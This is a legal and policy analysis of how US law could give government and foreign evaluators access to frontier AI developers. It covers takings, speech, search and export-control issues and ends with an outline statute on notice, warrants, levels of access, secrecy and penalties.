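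The last part of *Monsanto* also depends on the company getting something in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Supreme Court described the pesticide registration in *Monsanto* as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals and refused to treat ordinary sales of produce as a similar benefit. The government would argue that a frontier model is more like a dangerous chemical than ordinary produce. Its case would be stronger if Congress created a licence. According to Musser, some scholars think that even then the government cannot make a company give up its property to get one.

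A taking rarely stops a programme, because the Fifth Amendment allows takings if the government pays. In *Monsanto*, the Court overturned an order that had blocked the pesticide rules, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* is the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts wanted to publish what tobacco companies put in their products and offered them no way to claim payment. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why this was unconstitutional.

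Confidential access for regulators is easier to defend than publication. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, makes this point about AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it, although he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)). He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). A developer that had to hand over its weights could avoid that criticism by identifying exactly what it stood to lose.

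### When an official's presence is a taking

The property objection to a resident evaluator comes from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this right to enter was a physical taking, however little it cost the farms (Courthouse News). An evaluator who spent eight hours a day at Tarn for 240 days would be there for more than five times as many hours.

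OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* describes three limits on the ruling. First, an isolated trespass is not a taking. Second, access that property law has traditionally allowed, including searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment, is not a taking either. Third, the government can require access in exchange for a benefit such as a permit, if the condition has an "essential nexus" to the permit's purpose and is roughly proportional to it.

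So a short inspection under a valid warrant should raise no separate property problem. Requiring a permanent evaluator at a company that needs no permit is legally much riskier. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, feared that the ruling would threaten ordinary inspections, such as those of food products and preschools, but the majority answered that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings (Lewis & Clark Law School). Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as also allowing access that protects the public from a risk. That reading would help the government, but it would still be safer for Congress to make accepting the evaluator a condition of a licence.

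Private evaluators may have a weaker legal claim to access than government officials. The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) suggests that the Court may have meant to distinguish public officials from private parties with a role in regulation. If so, Tarn could object more strongly to inspections by Hale's staff than to inspections by the Commerce Department's.

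Losing such a case might not cost the government much. A desk and a security pass are worth very little compared with a frontier model, and Congress could pay for them.

### Is an inspection compelled speech?

The First Amendment is a weak defence against most document demands, because handing over an existing report does not require a company to express an opinion. It matters more when a law makes the company write something new. LawAI explains that, under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, the government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information. Courts apply much closer scrutiny to laws that force a company to state a judgement.

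A November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling gives some idea of which disclosures a law might be able to compel. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The amount of computing an AI developer uses and its models' test scores resemble the disclosures the court allowed, while a published forecast of whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks more like those it blocked. A law could avoid much of the difficulty by collecting the raw results confidentially and letting evaluators write the forecast.

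Developers might also argue that weights are speech. Lu notes that courts have accepted some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code was protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But many courts distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function, and nobody learns an idea by reading billions of weights. A developer could reply that it trained the model to express certain values, and that the weights reflect those choices. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which its publisher presents as a starting point for further work, finds that algorithms or outputs may have some protection, but not enough to rule out regulation.

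Social media companies have recently struggled with a similar argument against California's restrictions on the personalised feeds that platforms show to children. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the main restrictions in September 2025, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). Judge Edward Davila refused again on 5 August 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He found that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that the law infringed their speech rights (Law360, *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). These were early rulings, and the cases could still end differently. But limiting what a feed shows interferes with expression more than an inspection does.

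Even if weights are speech, an evaluator who examines them does not stop Tarn from releasing the model. A power to block the release would raise a much harder First Amendment question, so Congress might draft the access rules to survive if a court struck that power down.

### Cloud companies and their customers' data

Lu examines laws that would make cloud companies report on customers who train large AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which hides data from the cloud company even while its machines process it. The company can see how much computing a customer uses, but it may therefore be unable to see what the customer is doing with it.

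Lu thinks the government can probably obtain usage totals, names and payment details without a warrant. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision about dialled telephone numbers, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for routine business information they give a company. Lu treats the contents of encrypted files differently, comparing encryption to a lock and relying on later decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their location. Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives no right to stop the government translating. Lu answers that a key is designed to keep people out. Courts had not settled the matter when the article appeared in autumn 2025.

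Whether the Fourth Amendment applies can also depend on whether the law requires a company to search or only to report what it finds. Federal law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but does not require them to look for such images. Several courts have therefore treated a platform's own scanning as a private search, which the Fourth Amendment does not cover. If a law ordered cloud companies to look through training data, the government could not use that defence.

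Cloud companies might say that customers agreed to monitoring in the terms of service. Judges have disagreed on this, and Lu points out that the three companies' terms state that customers control their own data.

Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, because it would contradict the company's promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved the question. This argument is less convincing than the article's Fourth Amendment argument. Companies advertise many features of their products, and if advertising a feature made it protected speech, car safety rules would be open to the same challenge. The Fourth Amendment argument is enough to make a general backdoor legally risky.

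Inspectors of a frontier developer can avoid most of this by asking the developer, rather than the cloud company, for the keys. They can still use the cloud company's totals to check the developer's declarations. Suppose Tarn declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and nothing else. If the cloud company's bills show 1.3 million, 400,000 chip-days are unexplained, and the government has specific evidence for a warrant. This check uses no other customer's data. It fails if Tarn owns the data centre, since the totals then come from Tarn.

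### Which access is safest in law?

The ranking below assumes that the law lets developers go to a judge before they face a penalty. Without that option, everything except ordinary use of a public model and routine usage totals becomes much riskier.

| Access, from lowest legal risk to highest | Main objection | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a public model | Almost none | Using it as any customer can |
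| Usage totals from a cloud company | Little privacy in routine business data | Asking only for facts the company already records |
| Specified internal records | Too broad a demand | A narrow subpoena |
| Querying an unreleased model | Search of private property | An order naming the model and the tests |
| Copying weights | Loss of a very valuable secret | Testing at the developer's site, or secrecy with a right to compensation |
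| A resident evaluator | Physical taking; a warrant fits badly | A licence that makes access a condition |
| Other customers' encrypted data | Search of people whom nobody suspects | Leaving it alone |

If AI developers needed a licence, requiring them to host a resident evaluator would probably be constitutionally safer than requiring them to provide a copy of their model weights, because any compensation owed for the evaluator's presence would be small.

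No court has decided whether AI development is closely regulated, whether weights are speech, whether a developer that must give its weights to the government in confidence has lost property, or whether an evaluator can stay in a developer's office indefinitely. Congress has not passed a law that would require courts to answer these questions. The nearest case is xAI's appeal in the Ninth Circuit. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not decided it ten days later. The appeal concerns public summaries of training data, so even a clear win for xAI might not protect a developer from an evaluator who must keep its secrets.

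## What would a law admitting foreign AI evaluators have to contain?

The Hawley-Blumenthal, Warner and FRONTIER bills do not give foreign governments access to American AI developers. Britain or Japan might want to check a model that millions of its people use, and if countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the others' companies were complying. Congress could give foreign evaluators their own right of entry, let them in with American escorts, or have an American institute test the models and share the results.

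### Three ways to involve foreign evaluators

Britain gives IAEA inspectors their own right of entry, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, so the article argues that governments could start without new technology.

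Foreign inspectors would be very independent but would also have an excellent opportunity to steal. Congress would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials read an American company's messages. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on slowing automated AI research, but that is much easier to support than letting foreign inspectors into company offices.

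The United States has accepted a rival's inspectors at a private company's plant before. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the treaty let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the sites, but not enter. AI evaluators would learn very little if they had to stay outside.

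A law on AI evaluators could adopt the compromise in the US nuclear Act of 2006. An American agency would approve each foreign evaluator by name and send its own officials along. The government could delay a visit or reject someone it distrusted, which would make the evaluators less independent, but they would still see the evidence for themselves. Congress has passed two laws of this kind.

An American institute could also do all the testing and share its findings with foreign partners. Governments already have a forum for such cooperation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK coordinates it (British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement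 and evaluations driven forward*). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The network is not based on a treaty, and China is not a member. The network cannot demand a model from a company, and its members can decide what to share.

Partners could make shared testing more useful by writing some of the tests. Japan might send questions in Japanese, for example, and the American institute could run them and return the model's answers. But Japan would have to trust the institute to test the right model and pass on everything it learned.

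| Arrangement | Independence | Risk of theft | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign evaluators with their own right of entry | High | High | Very low |
| Named foreign evaluators with American escorts | Medium | Medium | Low, although Congress has passed similar nuclear and chemical laws |
| An American institute that shares its results | Low | Low | The best of the three |

Sharing results has the best chance of being enacted because Congress could add it to a testing law it might pass anyway. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026). Warner's bill would also open the NSA's test facility to "qualified independent expert participants" and sets no nationality rule for them (U.S. Senate). The NSA would probably still turn most foreigners away.

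Sharing would satisfy close allies, but not a government that distrusts the United States. A law admitting escorted evaluators is harder to pass but would be useful to more countries, so the outline statute below admits them.

### What treaty proposals ask of national law

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, would have countries stop companies from developing AI far more capable than people. Article IX requires each country to make a national agency responsible for penalising banned research, and to change its statutes if necessary. The commentary cites the US chemical weapons Act of 1998 as a precedent for restricting private companies to meet a treaty commitment. It also suggests that the US government could use its power to take private property, with compensation, to gather AI chips in monitored sites.

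The draft is less useful on getting inspectors into a building. Once the agreement's Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to provide access, but Article X does not explain what happens if the building's owner refuses. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the draft also makes no exception for constitutional limits, so the United States would break the agreement if an American judge refused a warrant.

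Under Article IV, a medium-sized training run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. John Yoo's objection to foreign inspectors holding American public power would be much stronger here, because a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's work, whereas OPCW inspectors only collect facts. Congress could largely avoid this objection by letting foreign inspectors give advice and leaving the decision to an American official.

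*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. Both drafts are more useful as lists of what a treaty might cover than as legal texts.

International lawyers have also written about the subject on the legal website Just Security. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' warnings about AI make international legal work urgent. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Binding private American developers to such audits would still require a statute.

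Congress could pass such a law before a treaty is agreed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with special rules above a threshold of training compute, and a national law could use the same threshold. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of the verification methods working within months. The United States could therefore test a system on its own companies first and admit foreign evaluators later.

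### Clause 1: Legal basis

The law would admit evaluators only while an agreement with their government or an international body was in force. The nuclear Act has the same condition, since the government must tell the judge that the Additional Protocol is in force. Congress should also pass the statute before the agreement binds the United States, as it did with the nuclear Act.

Nuclear inspection laws rely on a treaty, and AI does not have one yet. The Additional Protocol lists the permitted purposes of a visit, which helps a judge decide whether a request is legitimate. An AI agreement would need purposes that are just as specific, such as checking whether a company has trained a model above an agreed size. If evaluators could visit to find out whether a model was "safe", they could ask for almost anything.

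Congress could use an ordinary statute to authorise agreements with particular countries, so the agreements would not have to be treaties. In practice a statute usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, while a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all senators vote. The statute could also require the other country to admit American evaluators on the same terms.

### Clause 2: Developers and cloud companies

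The law would cover any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The MIRI draft would monitor training runs ten thousand times smaller, as well as any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A law that broad could cover many universities, and a small team of evaluators could not keep up.

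Developers would report their large models to the Commerce Department, much as makers of centrifuge parts report their exports. But a nuclear declaration describes a site, and a developer can copy a model to another data centre within hours. The AI law should therefore cover every copy a company controls, wherever that copy is stored.

Cloud companies would have to report how much computing power the developer used and give evaluators access to the machines the developer rents. They would not have to give access to other customers' data.

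### Clause 3: Levels of access

Evaluators would begin with the least intrusive access that might answer their question, and go further only if it did not:

- querying the model with its usual safeguards on
- querying it with those safeguards off
- reading specified records about its training and safety
- running and retraining a copy on the developer's own machines.

The European Commission can already demand this level of access. The American law should also require that model weights stay with the developer, much as the MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site.

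These limits resemble managed access, which suits a uranium plant better than an AI model. Inspectors can still measure the uranium entering and leaving a centrifuge that Brazil has covered, but evaluators have no comparable measurement of what a hidden part of a model can do. The law could let the company conceal how it trained the model, when that is irrelevant to the evaluation, but not what the model can do. The company should also give evaluators a digital fingerprint of the weights it actually uses.

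The law should leave the details to regulations, because inspection methods will change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection rules to need continuous revision, since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

### Clause 4: How to choose whom to inspect

The OPCW's random selection of chemical plants is a better guide here than the nuclear system, but selecting randomly among about five frontier developers would add little. Evaluators could instead visit every company twice a year, with the week and the model chosen at random.

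The law also needs a way to respond to suspicious activity. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computer use should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. For example, evaluators might visit whenever a cloud company billed a developer for 10 per cent more computing than the developer had declared. A judge could accept this as a neutral rule because no official would pick the target. For a developer with its own data centre, the rule would need another measure, such as electricity use.

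The chemical weapons Act limits inspections at some types of plant to 20 a year nationwide, and the MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Twenty is a modest number for thousands of chemical plants, but if a country had five AI developers, it could mean four inspections each, or 20 of the same company. The AI law should therefore limit the number of visits per company.

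### Clause 5: Consent, then a warrant

As under the nuclear Act, the Commerce Department would give notice, ask for consent and, if refused, seek a warrant. This procedure should satisfy the constitutional limits on searches.

The nuclear timetable would give a developer time to destroy evidence, so the notice should require the developer to keep all relevant logs and model versions while it decides whether to consent. The developer could still lawfully refuse, but destroying the evidence would be an offence.

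A nuclear warrant also covers a short visit, but testing a model might take weeks. An AI warrant could last up to 30 days and list the model, the tests and the records.

The company should have a chance to object. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that receives an emergency order can ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary of commerce has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). An AI inspection law could use the same procedure and have the company keep its evidence intact in the meantime.

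### Clause 6: Who the evaluators are

The United States would accept or reject each evaluator individually, as it does with IAEA inspectors. The law should allow both partner governments and an international body to propose evaluators. In the 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements used the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

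If the government had an unlimited right to reject evaluators, it could block every visit. The law could require it to accept at least half the people on each list.

The nuclear Act bans inspectors who are nationals of countries designated as supporters of terrorism. That ban doesn't cover China, America's main competitor in AI. Banning Chinese evaluators would reduce the risk of theft but make the law useless for an agreement with China. It would be better to vary access by nationality. Allied evaluators might retrain a model on the developer's machines, while Chinese ones could query it and watch an American official run the deeper tests.

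Congress should not require foreign evaluators to hold an American security clearance, which normally only citizens can get. It could instead accept a background check by a trusted partner government. Evaluators from other countries would need separate vetting and narrower access. All evaluators should agree not to work for a competing developer for two years.

### Clause 7: Permission under export controls

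Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the United States. Scher and colleagues explain that an American company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it shares such technology with a foreign person. Letting a British evaluator look at controlled code on a screen in California without a licence could therefore be illegal.

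A warrant could require a developer to show a foreign evaluator its model while export law forbids the developer from doing so. Anthropic's experience with export controls in June 2026 showed that this risk is real.

The statute should make the government's approval of an evaluator count as an export licence for the access listed in the notice or warrant. US export rules already have a licence exception for IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. For AI, Congress should write the permission into the statute, since the Bureau of Industry and Security could otherwise stop an evaluation by withholding a licence. The permission would not let evaluators send controlled technology home in their notes, so an American official would have to check what they took away.

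The nuclear rule that lets companies withhold export-controlled military technology would be dangerous to copy. If the government put frontier models in that category, evaluators might be unable to examine them at all.

### Clause 8: Secrecy and compensation

The law should combine the nuclear Act's exemption from public records requests with the chemical weapons Act's prison terms for leaks and its right to compensation.

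Evaluators also need to be able to warn people. Dario Amodei's offer to host outside evaluators at Anthropic included a right to publish key findings about risks, incidents, and the access they were given or denied (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). The statute should protect the same right, but let officials remove trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker.

Compensation is harder to copy because the owner of a stolen paint formula might lose millions of dollars, while a frontier developer whose weights were stolen could lose billions. That is a strong reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises. The agreement should also waive in advance evaluators' immunity for theft, so that the government can prosecute any who steal.

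The chemical weapons Act's sanctions on inspectors apply even to accidental leaks. Few AI evaluators would accept that risk when they could earn much more elsewhere, so Congress should reserve such sanctions for deliberate or reckless leaks.

### Clause 9: Penalties

Suppose Orrin Systems, a fictional developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, refuses to admit evaluators for ten days. The table applies the penalties in four laws and bills to this refusal, although none of them covers foreign evaluators.

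| Law or bill | Calculation | Amount | Time Orrin takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Act of 2006, maximum civil penalty | 10 × $25,000 | $250,000 | 3 minutes |
| Warner's bill (S.5061), minimum fine | 10 × $100,000 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S.2938), minimum fine | 10 × $1 million | $10 million | 2 hours |
| EU AI Act, maximum fine | 3% × $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

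Inflation adjustments have raised the nuclear figure to $391,060. Under S.5061, Orrin would pay only if it sold the model for ten days without the NSA's security guidance and did not comply within the seven-day grace period. Under S.2938, the fine would apply even if the model was not on sale. The EU figure is the maximum for the whole case, so it would not grow if Orrin held out longer. The Commission could also choose a much smaller fine.

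Whether a fine deters Orrin depends on how much it gains by refusing. Suppose an evaluation would delay a new product by ten days, at a cost of $50 million a day. Refusing would save Orrin $500 million, so a $10 million fine would not deter it. Under the maximum EU fine, Orrin would expect to lose money by refusing if it thought it had more than a 42 per cent chance of paying the fine in full.

But under S.2938's ban on release, Orrin would gain nothing by refusing, however small the fine. A statute for foreign evaluators should include the same ban and also stop a developer that refuses from expanding its own use of the model. Otherwise the developer could keep its best model for internal work.

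The daily fine should depend on turnover. At 5 per cent of daily turnover, the EU's maximum for obstructing an inspection of an AI system, Orrin would owe $55 million after ten days. The FRONTIER Act's fine for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million per violation per day, could reach $100 million per violation over the same period. Either fine should start only once the company defies a warrant or loses its challenge. The law should also keep the nuclear Act's five-year maximum prison sentence for wilful obstruction, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

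### Objections

The obvious objection is that foreign evaluators could spy. AI Frontiers answers that companies' secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers. This answer is fair for general research ideas but much weaker for weights, since one theft gives a rival the whole model. An evaluator might also discover an unpatched security flaw and pass it to an intelligence service. The rules on weights, escorts and notes would reduce these risks but could not remove them, so Congress should weigh the remaining risks against the danger of having no way to check a rival's models.

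Under the outline statute, an American official would approve each visit and only the US government could punish a company. This meets the objection that foreigners should not supervise American companies. American evaluators would also get the same access abroad. In a sceptical paper on AI regulation, Koonin warns that countries' self-interest will shape how they comply and that verification is harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Congress could allow for this by suspending visits from any country that stopped admitting Americans. It could also make the law expire after seven years unless renewed, as S.2938 does with its testing programme.

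The MIRI draft lets its international technical body request copies of models from monitored training runs. If that body kept the weights in another country, an American court might be unable to protect them or get them back. The outline statute avoids this problem by keeping the tests on the developer's machines.

A developer could also hide its own copy in a foreign data centre. An American warrant would not let evaluators enter that building, but a court could order the company to provide access to any copy it controlled. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already makes American cloud companies hand over data they hold abroad under such orders. The order might conflict with the other country's law, so the agreement should require each government to permit the access.

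Finally, there may not be enough skilled evaluators. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate should have no such limit and pay much more.

Twenty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which Orrin earns in about two hours. A small levy on developers could cover this without letting any company choose or pay its own evaluators. The two-year ban on joining a competitor could still deter recruits, so the government might have to pay them for part of the ban. Partner countries could also share specialists, so a small country could contribute one expert in biological weapons, for example, without building a whole team.
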